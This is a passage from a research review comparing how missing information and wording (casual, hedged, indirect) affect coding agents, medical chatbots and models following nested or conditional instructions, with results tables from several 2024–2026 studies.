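| All information, formal | "The export function raises an IndexError when a customer has no orders. It should produce a file containing only the header row. To reproduce the error, create a customer and select Export. The error occurs with Python 3.11 on Ubuntu 22.04. A customer reported it on 3 March." |
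| All information, casual | "Fix the export, it crashes with an IndexError when a customer has no orders. Make it give a file with just the header row. To see the crash, make a new customer and hit Export. Python 3.11, Ubuntu 22.04. A customer flagged it on 3 March." |
| Problem and desired behaviour, casual | "Fix the export, it crashes with an IndexError when a customer has no orders. Make it give a file with just the header row." |
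| Problem only, casual | "Fix the export, it crashes with an IndexError when a customer has no orders." |

The first two variants differ only in style, and the last three only in information. Given the shortest one, the agent could stop the crash by producing an empty file, a file with a header row or a message that there are no orders. Only the file with a header row would pass a hidden check for that row. The agent might still choose it if the project's other exports write a header row when they have no data.

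### Seven models on realistic requests

For the main comparison, Kim and colleagues gave seven models each task twice, once with the original description and once as a casual request. Some casual requests contained only the problem statement and others also included some additional information, in about the same proportions as the real requests. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved, averaged over three runs.

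| Model | Original description | Realistic request | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | 8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | 5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | 5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | 4.0 |

(The researchers calculated the drops before rounding.)

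Every model solved fewer tasks with realistic requests, by 6.4 points on average. The drop was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for feature requests (3.7 points). Six of the seven models also cost slightly more to run, which suggests they did extra work to find information missing from the requests. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second.

These losses are moderate, at 10% to 16% of each model's original success rate. If the agents could solve a task at all, they could usually still solve it from a sparse request. Even with the full description, the agents failed about half or more of the tasks, and most of those failures must have some cause other than a sparse request.

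Kim and colleagues did not test the strongest models of 2026, and they say their findings may not extend to GPT-5.6, Opus 5 and Kimi K3. A stronger model might be better at inferring the desired behaviour from the surrounding code. There is no sign of this among the seven models they tested, since the better ones lost about as large a share of their successes as the weaker ones, but those seven cover a limited range of ability.

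### Which information matters

The researchers then gave four of the models (the two from DeepSeek and the two MiMo models) casual versions of the bug reports and removed one type of information at a time. Averaged over the four models, the results were:

| What the bug report contains | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| All five types of information | 56% |
| No additional information | 54% |
| No environment details either | 55% |
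| No steps to reproduce either | 54% |
| Problem statement only | 46% |

Kim and colleagues found that removing the first three types lowered success by 1.8 points in total, with no reliable loss from any of them. Removing the desired behaviour lowered success by another 8 points, a statistically reliable loss for all four models. In further tests using only the DeepSeek models, adding the desired behaviour to other combinations of information raised success every time, by 6.4 to 10.4 points.

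A likely explanation is that the agent can find some of the missing information itself. It can check software versions with a command and often trigger the crash by running the code. For about 100 of the bug reports, the researchers had taken the environment details from the system the agent would work in. But the agent can't look up what the developer wants unless the code or its documentation shows it.

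The 8 points may overstate what a developer would gain from an extra sentence. Each SWE-bench Pro task comes with a list of requirements specifying the behaviour the hidden checks look for, and Kim and colleagues merged these lists into the descriptions before sorting them. In bug reports, many of those requirements would naturally count as desired behaviour. Removing them could take away details that a real developer would never think to mention and might not care about, since the developer in the invented example, for instance, might be happy with any file that opens.

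There is weaker evidence that stating the motivation behind a feature helps. Doing so raised the success rate of DeepSeek V4 Flash by 7.1 points, but the other three models gained only 1.8 to 2.8 points, which could be due to chance. Even for DeepSeek V4 Flash, the gain shrank to 2.6 points when the request also contained additional information. A feature request already states the wanted result, which probably limits what the motivation can add. For example, one of the benchmark's requests, for the web framework Django, reads in full: "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command." The agent can build that option without knowing why anybody wants it.

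Only 5.4% of developers' real bug reports stated the desired behaviour, compared with 73.5% of those in the tests, and only 8.9% of their real feature requests gave a motivation, compared with 96.1% in the tests. Developers could therefore improve their bug reports by adding a sentence in ordinary language about what should happen. Problem statements with the desired behaviour led to 3.8 to 6.1 points more success than those with additional information such as links. Agents could also ask for the desired behaviour, but Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely ask for clarification.

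### What the style experiment changed

Comparing the formal and casual versions that kept all their information isolates the effect of wording. For bug fixes, the casual style changed the four models' success rates by between −1.6 and +0.9 points, with an average of zero. For feature requests, the changes ranged from −3.9 to +0.7 points and averaged −1.8. None of the eight differences was statistically reliable. The margins of error allow for a moderate effect on a single model, but a large effect across models is unlikely.

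This result does not show that hedging is harmless, because Kim and colleagues never varied hedging on its own. They changed four aspects of style together, so that the rewritten requests were casual, confident, mostly phrased as commands, and mostly free of "I" and "my". They told GPT-5.4 to turn uncertain expressions into confident ones, so the rewriting removed hedges and added none. The experiment did not test requests like "I think the export might be crashing when there are no orders, could you maybe take a look?"

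Changing all four aspects at once could also hide effects that cancel each other out. Casual vocabulary might make a request slightly harder to interpret while a direct command makes it slightly easier, leaving an average effect close to zero. In a check of 100 pairs, human reviewers nearly always agreed that the rewritten version was closer to a command, but mostly saw no difference in the use of the first person. The experiment therefore mainly tested casual commands against formal statements.

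This may explain why the email assistants that Chen and colleagues studied seemed much more sensitive to wording. Their performance fell most when requests became indirect, whereas the coding requests became more direct. Formal wording also hurt the email assistants, but the coding agents did about as well with the formal originals as with the casual versions. The effect of a style seems to depend on the system and the task, so the coding results may not apply to, say, hedged messages to a medical chatbot.

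### A benchmark that changed content and style together

An earlier benchmark produced larger drops, but its design does not show what caused them. *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025) uses usage data from a popular coding assistant to rewrite formal problem descriptions as the kind of message developers type into a chat window. It reports that the usual tests overestimate some models' abilities by more than 50% on public benchmarks and by about 10% to 16% on a private one. These figures are relative, so they should be compared with the 10% to 16% of its original success rate that each model lost in Kim and colleagues' study, not the 6.4-point drop.

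Kim and colleagues point out that the rewriting in *Saving SWE-Bench* changed several properties of each description at once. Shortening the full formal report about the export function to "export crashes when there's no orders, fix it" makes it more casual and also removes the sentence about the header row. If the agent then fails, the cause could be the casual wording, the missing sentence or both. To separate these causes, researchers would need the two middle variants in the table of invented reports, which change one thing at a time.

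The large difference between the public and private benchmarks suggests another possible cause, which is that models may have seen the public problem descriptions in training and benefited from recognising the original text. Any rewriting could weaken that advantage. However, the benchmarks also used different programming languages and tasks, so the difference does not establish this. Recognising the exact wording probably mattered little in the newer experiment, which also used public tasks, because rewording bug reports without removing information did not reduce performance on average.

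### Students' prompts

*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined the difference between what beginners' programming requests contain and how they are worded. Students and teachers had suspected that beginners fail to get working code from language models because they lack the technical vocabulary. The study tested this with 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had each taken one programming course. The students saw a function's name, its inputs and a few examples of correct results, then described in words what the function should do. A model wrote the code from the description.

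In one task, the function had to calculate a grocery bill with sales tax. A student explained how to multiply prices by quantities, add them up and apply the tax, but the code failed some checks. The student then added that the result should have no more than two decimal places, and the new code passed.

In the vocabulary experiment, the researchers replaced the students' terms for 12 programming concepts, one at a time, with other terms that students use, such as "whole number" for "integer". They ran the original and altered prompts through two versions of Llama 3.1. Most changes had little effect, and replacing a student's odd term with the standard one did not reliably improve the results. Some replacements made the results worse, such as "set" for "list" and "print" for "return", but these words mean different things in programming, so the replacements changed the information in the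 prompt as well as its style.

Lucchetti and colleagues also divided each task into "clues", the facts that a model needs to write the correct function. Students' final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they contained all the clues and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. The researchers claim that prompts with missing clues "almost always fail", but a 40% success rate does not support this. Some incomplete prompts worked because the function's name implied what the student had left out.

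Many students responded to a failure by rewording the prompt without adding anything. Those who kept returning to the same wrong results eventually solved the task 30% of the time, compared with 72% for the others. Of the 44 attempts that escaped such a loop, 33 did so by adding a clue or by adding detail to an existing one.

This part of the study is weaker evidence than the vocabulary experiment because nobody tested whether adding the missing clues to failed prompts would make them work. The researchers also chose the clues partly from what successful prompts contained, so some relation between clues and success is unsurprising. The removal experiment by Kim and colleagues avoids both problems and uses much newer models.

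### Standing instructions in AGENTS.md files

Developers can also put information in a file instead of repeating it in every request. The agent receives this file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with each task. It typically describes the project's layout, gives the commands for running tests and sets rules for writing code. More than 60,000 public projects have one. Because people write these files specifically for agents, researchers can use them to test whether longer instructions aimed at the machine improve its work.

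Instruction files such as AGENTS.md do not seem to help agents solve more tasks overall. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects that had such a file. Compared with using no file, the agents' success rate was 2.4 percentage points higher with the developers' own file and about 2 points lower with one written by a language model. Either difference could be due to chance. The model-written files also raised the cost of a task by more than 20%.

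The agents followed the instructions in the files, so the files must have failed for some reason other than being ignored or misunderstood. For example, agents used the tool uv 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost.

Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear relation between success and the length of the files, which ranged from 24 to 2,003 words. They compared files across different projects, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a developer expanded a particular file. But they also found that model-written files mostly repeat the project's documentation, so extra length might add little. When the researchers deleted that documentation, these files raised success by 2.7% on average.

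Extra detail in the task description had a much larger effect. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite existing SWE-bench tasks in a fixed format with sections for the expected behaviour and a precise specification. Without any standing file, GPT-5.2 then solved 70.8% of the tasks instead of 57.0%, and the smaller Qwen3 30B solved 46.9% instead of 30.3%. But the model that rewrote the descriptions had seen the correct solution. It was told not to reveal the solution, but a writer who knows the solution also knows which details matter. Developers reporting a bug usually don't know the solution, so their extra effort would probably help less.

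A second experiment also found no clear improvement in success rates. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested newer versions of two agents on up to 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its attempts without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex solved 58.8% without and 56.9% with. With so few tasks, the study had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect, so a modest benefit remains possible.

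Khatri attributes the near misses to a lack of engineering skill rather than missing knowledge about the project. In one, the agent should have renewed a login token before it expired, but it waited for a failure and retried. Whether this was a lack of skill depends on the request. If the developer had not asked for early renewal, the agent was also missing information, which belongs in the request rather than in a general file.

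Standing instructions may still save time. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding*, had Codex repeat 124 small changes from 10 projects with and without an AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median running time was 29% shorter and the median output was 17% shorter. The median total text processed, including everything the agent read, hardly changed. The researchers did not measure whether the code was correct. They also selected files that covered coding conventions and project structure, so their results may not conflict with the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues found with other files and larger changes.

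In one of Khatri's projects, the instruction file warned that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With this warning, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per attempt, down from 3.7 without it, and finished nearly a quarter sooner. Khatri calls this result exploratory, as it comes from only five tasks.

*The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) notes that it is still unclear which kinds of instruction in these files help or hurt. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to leave out model-written files for now and to limit the files they write themselves to requirements missing from the project's documentation.

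## Hedged and incomplete messages to medical chatbots

The coding agents in Kim and colleagues' study coped well with casual wording, but the study did not test hedged requests. Other researchers have tested hedges on models that answer patients. A patient who writes "I think it may be getting worse" wants to know what is wrong and whether to see a doctor. A chatbot might give bad advice because the words "I think" and "may" affect its answer, or because the message omits a symptom that would change the answer.

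### Adding hedges to patients' messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways while trying to leave the medical facts unchanged. The messages were 61 questions from fictional cancer patients and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where clinicians answer health questions. Two changes swapped or removed the patient's gender. The others made the wording uncertain or "colorful" (more expressive), turned full stops into exclamation marks, put everything in capitals or lower case, or added typos or stray spaces.

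A small language model, Llama 3 8B, did the hedging. Its instructions were to make the patient "sound more unsure" with words such as "sort of", "possibly" and "suppose". In one case, a 51-year-old woman with melanoma, who started a new drug treatment a month ago, asks about a recent rash:

| Original | Uncertain version |
|---|---|
| "I've developed a rash on my arms and legs..." | "I think I've developed a rash on my arms and legs..." |
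| "Is this a side effect of my treatment..." | "Is this perhaps a side effect of my treatment..." |
| "...or should I be concerned about something else?" | "...or should I maybe be concerned about something else? I'm not sure." |

GPT-4, a large and a small Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered every version. The researchers extracted three yes-or-no recommendations from each answer: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource. Because a model's advice varies between runs, the researchers measured how often it changed when the model answered the original message again, and reported only the change beyond that rate. The table gives this extra change in percentage points for five of the nine alterations. The last column counts only switches to self-care that contradicted the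 clinicians' answers.

| Alteration | Self-care advice changed | Visit advice changed | Test or referral advice changed | Wrongly switched to self-care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Colorful wording | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Stray spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Hedging changed the advice on self-care in about 10 more cases per 100 than repetition alone did. Capital letters, which carry no medical information, changed it in about five more, and the margins of error for the two overlap. About half of hedging's effect may therefore be a reaction to any change to the text. Hedging also led to slightly fewer wrong switches to self-care than capitals or stray spaces did, but these differences are well within the margins of error.

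Gourabathina and colleagues add that the alterations did not change the models' overall accuracy on these messages, so other errors must have become less common as wrongly reduced care became more common. They also ran the test with the randomness in the models' output turned off, but they assume a 0% rate of change for the original messages in the text and list 24% in the table.

The researchers chose uncertain wording because anxious patients tend to write that way, and they cite research that associates it with women's writing. If hedges do change chatbots' answers, asking patients to write more confidently would burden people who are already worried about their health.

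### Whether a hedge is noise or evidence

*The Medium is the Message* assumes that hedging a message doesn't change the right answer. For each case, the researchers took the right answer from a clinician's response to the original message and applied it to every altered version, without having a clinician judge the hedged messages.

In real conversation, a hedge can be evidence. In the melanoma message, "I think I've developed a rash" makes the patient sound less sure of the symptom, which might suggest a faint rash, since she can see her own skin. "Perhaps" and "maybe" only soften questions she was already asking, so a doctor learns almost nothing new from them. None of these hedges removes a fact from the message. By contrast, the maze planner failed with a vague location such as "somewhere near the middle" because it needed the missing detail.

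Even when a hedge is evidence that a patient is less likely to be getting worse, it may not change the right advice. Suppose that 80% of patients who write "It's getting worse" really are getting worse, compared with 50% of those who write "I think it may be getting worse". A doctor who wants to see anyone with at least a 20% chance of getting worse will see both groups. A doctor who only has time for patients with a chance above 60% will see just the first group, and so should give different advice to patients who hedge.

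A chatbot might have learned from real conversations that people hedge more about mild symptoms, so it could sensibly infer from a hedged message that the patient is less ill. In this experiment, the result would count as an error, because the rewriting model added hedges to every message regardless of how ill the patient was.

A fairer test is to show doctors the hedged messages too. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) took a step towards this in *The MedPerturb Dataset*. They had 36 medical students judge original and altered cases, with no student seeing two versions of the same case, and report that the models' decisions were less stable than the students' when gender or style changed.

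The study measured stability with *mutual information*, which is high when the answer to the original message helps to predict the answer to the altered one. A model that never recommends self-care gives the same answer every time, yet it scores zero because there is no variation to predict. The models in the study almost never recommended self-care, so this measure may have made them look less stable than they were.

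*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improved on both earlier studies. Ten physicians, with an average of 12 years of experience, judged the messages, and the majority view of three physicians on the original message counted as the right answer. GPT-4o wrote the hedged versions and was told to hedge sparingly. In the paper's example, "Should I be worried?!" becomes "I'm not sure if I should be worried?"

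The researchers then kept only the cases where the rewording did not change the physicians' majority recommendation. In these cases, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points, Llama 3.3 70B's by 3.5 and MedGemma's by 1.3. Qwen2.5 32B lost 13.0 points and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 14.2.

The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but that comparison means little because the researchers had selected cases where the physicians' recommendations were stable. The models' losses are more informative because nobody selected cases by how the models behaved. However, these losses are averages over four kinds of change (uncertain wording, colorful wording and the two gender changes), so they don't show the effect of hedges alone. The researchers also acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no recommendation doesn't prove that two messages mean the same to a physician, who might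 recommend a visit in both cases but be less worried about one.

On the hedged messages, individual physicians correctly judged whether the patient needed a visit 90.7% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 81.6% of the time. On self-care, they were about equal, at 80.9% and 81.6%. These scores do not show how hedging affected accuracy, because the paper's scores for the original messages come from a different mix of cases.

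The studies also found errors in different directions. In *The Medium is the Message*, altered messages led models to recommend less care. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and altered wording often made this worse. The 2025 paper claims only that the advice changes, not that it reliably changes in one direction. Patients therefore have no rule to follow, such as sounding more certain to get an appointment.

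Hedges sometimes help the model. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy dropped when a prompt stated somebody else's opinion assertively, and it advises GPT-4o users to hedge. If a patient writes "My neighbour says it's shingles, but I'm not sure", the hedge shows how much weight the neighbour's opinion deserves. A system that ignored all hedges would do worse here.

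Clinicians hedge for the same reason when they write to each other. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tests whether models keep expressions of doubt when they summarise clinical notes or rewrite them for patients. It treats turning a hedged statement into a certain one as the most worrying distortion. If "possible pneumonia" in a note becomes "pneumonia" in the summary, the next doctor may stop looking for another cause.

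### Politeness and indirect requests

The three studies led by Gourabathina did not vary politeness. But English speakers often phrase requests indirectly to be polite, and Chen and colleagues' email agents often failed to take required actions when a request was indirect.

This result probably does not extend to every kind of politeness. "Please send the report to Anna" is polite but still a command, so it gives the system no reason not to act. "It would be lovely if Anna could see the report" might be a wish or an instruction.

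An indirect request may also do less harm when the system only has to reply. An email agent that mistakes a hint for a remark won't send the report the user wanted sent. A medical chatbot given the message "I don't want to waste anyone's time, but this rash is spreading" will still write some answer about the rash. But it might take the apology as a sign that the problem is minor, in which case politeness would raise the same question as hedging.

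### Members of the public with three chatbots

The patient-message experiments start from messages that already contain the relevant facts. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, instead let people decide what to tell the chatbot. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK up to two written scenarios each to act out, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

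The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website. Participants then chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

They also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions. The table compares this with what the models said in conversation with participants:

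| Model | Right level of care, given the full scenario | Relevant condition named, given the full scenario | Relevant condition named in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

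Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. Averaged over the three models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario, but mentioned one in only about 69% of conversations with participants. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition less than half as often as the conversations did. The first drop is at least partly due to what participants told the model. The second is larger, and better intent recovery alone would not fix it, because the model had already mentioned a relevant condition and the participant did not use it.

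The first drop may also overstate how much information was missing, because the researchers explicitly asked the model to name conditions when they gave it the full scenario. A participant who asked only "What should I do?" might have received sound advice that named no condition.

### What participants left out and what they misread

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. In one conversation about gallstones, the participant never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

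These participants had every symptom written in front of them, along with irrelevant details that the doctors had deliberately added. They left things out because they did not know which details mattered. A person with real pain has no written list and may forget a symptom or never connect it with the problem, but is less likely to forget to say where it hurts.

The models also mishandled the information they received. Two focused on a single term that was not central to the case ("pre-eclampsia" in one conversation and "Saudi Arabia" in another). One recommended a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. In two conversations, a model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more detail.

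Participants then had to choose among the models' suggestions, which averaged 2.21 conditions per conversation, with 34.0% of them correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than chance. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A chatbot's own hedges matter because a reader with no medical training has little else to judge an answer by.

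Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues call the two messages "very similar" and present the case as an extreme example of inconsistency. But according to the caption to the published transcripts, only one of the participants said the headache had come on suddenly, so the messages differed in content as well as wording.

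Sudden onset is a classic warning sign of such a bleed, so the messages differed in information as well as wording. The advice to lie down was still wrong, because both participants had mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can also be signs of meningitis, another emergency. A doctor who heard those three symptoms would have asked how the headache began.

The effects of wording and missing information are hard to compare because the patient-message studies and the Oxford experiment measured different things with different models. The published Oxford transcripts would allow a direct comparison. Researchers could test two versions of each participant's message, one that removes the hedges but keeps the facts, and one that keeps the wording but adds the scenario's symptoms that the participant left out. If adding symptoms improved the advice much more than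 removing hedges did, teaching patients to write confidently would be a waste of effort.

Such a test should use the participants' own messages. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, 60.7% of the simulated patients named a relevant condition, a far higher share than among the real participants. The simulated patients also had trouble with different scenarios than real people did. The hedged messages in the patient-message studies also came from language models, so they may differ from how worried people hedge.

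### Newer models and the questions they do not ask

The Oxford team collected its data in 2024, and newer models have more medical knowledge. The researchers expected such models to score higher on benchmarks but could not say whether people using them would do any better.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) builds on their result. It uses the term *preformulation gap* for a stage that most medical evaluations skip, in which someone turns a patient's first account into a usable description of the case. Doctors do this by taking a history. In a classic study the paper cites, doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients. The paper therefore assesses whether models ask the key questions before they advise.

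*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on 500 medical conversations, rebuilt so that a model sees only what the patient has disclosed so far and must choose the next step. When the right step was to ask for more information, models given a short instruction about the task did so only 33.5% of the time, and they often recommended care too early. The instruction improved 10 of the 11 models, but explaining the task was not enough to fix this failure.

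Neither of these papers tested newer models with members of the public. If a chatbot asks "Did the headache start suddenly?", a patient can give a one-word answer, hedged or not, without having to know beforehand that the detail matters.

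## If-then rules in instructions

Once the patient has said whether the headache started suddenly, the chatbot still has to apply a rule, such as "If it started suddenly, tell them to call an ambulance." It could fail by losing track of the rule in a long conversation before the answer arrives, taking "it came on over lunch" to mean that the headache started gradually, choosing the wrong branch, or choosing the right branch but giving the wrong phone number.

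Zhou and colleagues blamed nested conditions for some of the failed route directions, but those directions were also the longest. Other studies come closer to separating the effect of conditions from the effects of length and wording.

### What "unless" leaves open

The office worker told the robot to try reception if the post room door was shut. Suppose she adds "unless it's after five", because reception closes then. Her instruction now has the form "if X, do Y, unless Z", and X and Z can each be true or false:

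| Door shut (X) | After five (Z) | What the instruction tells the robot | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Try reception | Nothing |
| Yes | Yes | Don't try reception | Whether to wait, knock or come back without the parcel |
| No | No | Nothing | Probably go in, as the rest of the request implies |
| No | Yes | Nothing | Probably go in, unless the errand can wait until morning |

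In strict logic, the sentence covers only the first row. The listener infers the second, because the speaker would have no reason to mention the time if the robot should try reception anyway. Most listeners also take "if the door's shut" to mean "only if", although a robot that went to reception with the door open would not break the rule as worded.

The table also assumes that the robot knows the facts, but the door may be ajar, or it may close after the robot has looked at it. A robot that waits outside the shut door all night has followed the rule. The speaker didn't say what to do if the door stays shut, perhaps because she never thought of it, so clearer wording of the part about reception would not have helped.

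### Judging and branching inside a model

A correct answer does not show whether a model judges the condition and chooses the branch in separate steps. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) looked for these two steps inside three small open models, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B. The main rule was "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight worked examples and a new number for the model to answer.

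A language model processes text in a series of layers, 34 of them in Gemma 3 4B. Each layer updates a long list of values for every word, and the values at the end of the prompt determine the next word. In *activation patching*, researchers copy these values from one run into another at a single layer and check whether the answer changes.

Suppose the model is about to answer "dog" for the number 7. Copying values from a run with the number 3 may change the answer to "cat", but the copied values could mean either "the condition is false" or "say cat". The researchers therefore also copied from runs with a swapped rule, where numbers above 5 give "cat" and the others give "dog":

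| Run that supplies the values | Condition in that run | Answer in that run | New answer if the layer holds the judgment | New answer if the layer holds the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, number 3 | False | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 7 | True | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 3 | False | dog | cat | dog |

In English prompts, layers 20 to 22 of Gemma 3 4B almost always produced the answers in the judgment column. At layer 23, the answers switched to those in the word column. The researchers found a judging stage in the middle layers of all three models and in all six prompt languages (English, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala). Of the 18 combinations of model and language, 17 met a strict criterion set in advance, and Qwen3 8B in Tamil narrowly missed it.

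For the branching stage, the researchers trained a method to find a small part of the internal state that switches the answer between "dog" and "cat". It succeeded on every held-out test item in all three models, but the same part switched between "fox" and "owl" at most 1.3% of the time. In Gemma 3 4B, the part found with English prompts also worked in Tamil and Chinese at least 97% of the time, as long as the answers were still "dog" and "cat". It therefore depends on the output words and not on the language of the rule.

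Thavarasa and Sukumar conclude that judging is a separable stage and that their methods found no such stage for branching. The contrast is weaker than it sounds because they tested the two differently. For branching, they took what they had found with one pair of words and tried it on another. For judging, they repeated the search with each new condition, including other thresholds, membership of a set and whether a letter is a vowel. They found a stage each time, but never copied a judgment from one kind of condition into a run with another.

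The searches with new conditions also used the kind of copy in the table's first row, which changes the judgment and the answer word together. They show that models handle different conditions at roughly similar depths, but not that a single mechanism judges them all. There is stronger evidence that the judgment is separate from the answer word, because a judgment copied from a run with the swapped rule still worked under the original rule.

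These results matter mainly to developers who monitor or steer models through their internal states. A steering method built around the word "refuse" may stop working when the rule says "decline", while one that targets the judgment should transfer better. People who write the rules have less reason to worry, since the models answered between 92.6% and 100% of the items correctly across the six languages, and Gemma 3 4B reached 98.4% with the outputs "block", "allow", "flag" and "approve". However, the eight worked examples could have taught a model the rule even if it had misread the sentence. The experiment also did not include hedged or roundabout versions, so it provides little evidence about how well models understand a casually worded condition.

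### Conditions that depend on a video

*Video-IFBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests conditions that are harder to judge, using about 1,500 instructions for more than 700 videos. Some instructions only list tasks. Others offer several branches, only one of which fits the video, or arrange the conditions in a tree that the model must follow to the right task. Many of the false conditions differ from the truth by one detail, such as a screen instead of a keyboard.

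The table shows how often two of the strongest models in the test addressed the right tasks, whether or not they met the other requirements:

| Model | 1–4 tasks, no conditions | 9 or more tasks, no conditions | Tree with 2–4 levels | Tree with 8–14 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.6% | 96.3% | 64.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, reasoning mode | 95.5% | 95.8% | 40.5% | 22.2% |

Listing more tasks did no harm, but even a shallow tree lowered success by 31 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 55 for Qwen3.5. Extra depth mattered less for Gemini 3 Pro, whose success rate was 64.6% at four levels and 55.6% at eight or more. If every level carried the same independent risk of error, going from four levels to eight would have squared the success rate, lowering it to about 42%. This comparison is rough because the deepest path in a tree need not be the correct one. *MM-CondChain* (2026), which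 tests chains of visual conditions, reports a relative drop in scores of 29% to 33% between two layers and six, and attributes it to compounding errors.

Some of these failures may come from misreading the video rather than from faulty if-then reasoning. A model that mistakes a keyboard for a screen will take the wrong branch even if it handles conditions perfectly. GPT-5.4, which received only 50 frames from each video, met every requirement of a tree instruction 7.6% of the time, compared with 46.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. The gap was much smaller on single tasks without conditions, where GPT-5.4 scored 34.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 52.3%. The models differ in other ways too, but missing frames would hurt most where one detail decides the branch.

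The position of the correct branch can also matter, so poor vision does not explain everything. Liu and colleagues moved the correct branch while keeping the video and the branches the same. Without its reasoning mode, Qwen3.5 397B addressed the right task 70.6% of the time when the correct branch came first and 29.4% when it came third. With reasoning, the same move lowered its success from 76.5% to 52.9%. Perhaps the model works down the list and stops at the first condition that seems to hold, so one early misjudgment keeps it from reaching the correct branch. The effect was smaller for Gemini 3 Flash, and Gemma 4 31B did slightly better when the correct branch came later.

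### Nested demands and long procedures

Nesting can also cause trouble without any conditions. Mao and Chen (2026), in *IFHierBench*, asked seven models for structured documents, such as a report with three sections, one of which must contain two subsections with requirements of their own. At depth 0, the requirements apply to the whole text, and each further level places some of them inside a smaller part. The table gives the share of documents that met every requirement:

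| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% |

Beyond depth 1, the growing number of requirements may explain much of GPT-5.5's decline. The model met 59.8% of individual requirements at depth 1 and 66.9% at depth 3, so the typical requirement did not become harder, but the model met all of them less often. The scoring is also strict, because a mistake in an outer section fails everything inside it.

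The video benchmark tests the effect of the number of requirements more directly. On instructions with a single task and no conditions, Gemini 3 Pro met every requirement 62.7% of the time when there were one to four, and 46.9% of the time when there were nine or more.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested conditions within long procedures in *LogicIF*. They turned 426 computer programs into step-by-step English instructions, averaging 662 words, and had models carry them out without running code. GPT-5 followed 90.9% of the easy instructions and 74.1% of the hard ones. An instruction counted as followed only if the model got the results and the intermediate counts right for every test input, with about seven inputs per instruction on average.

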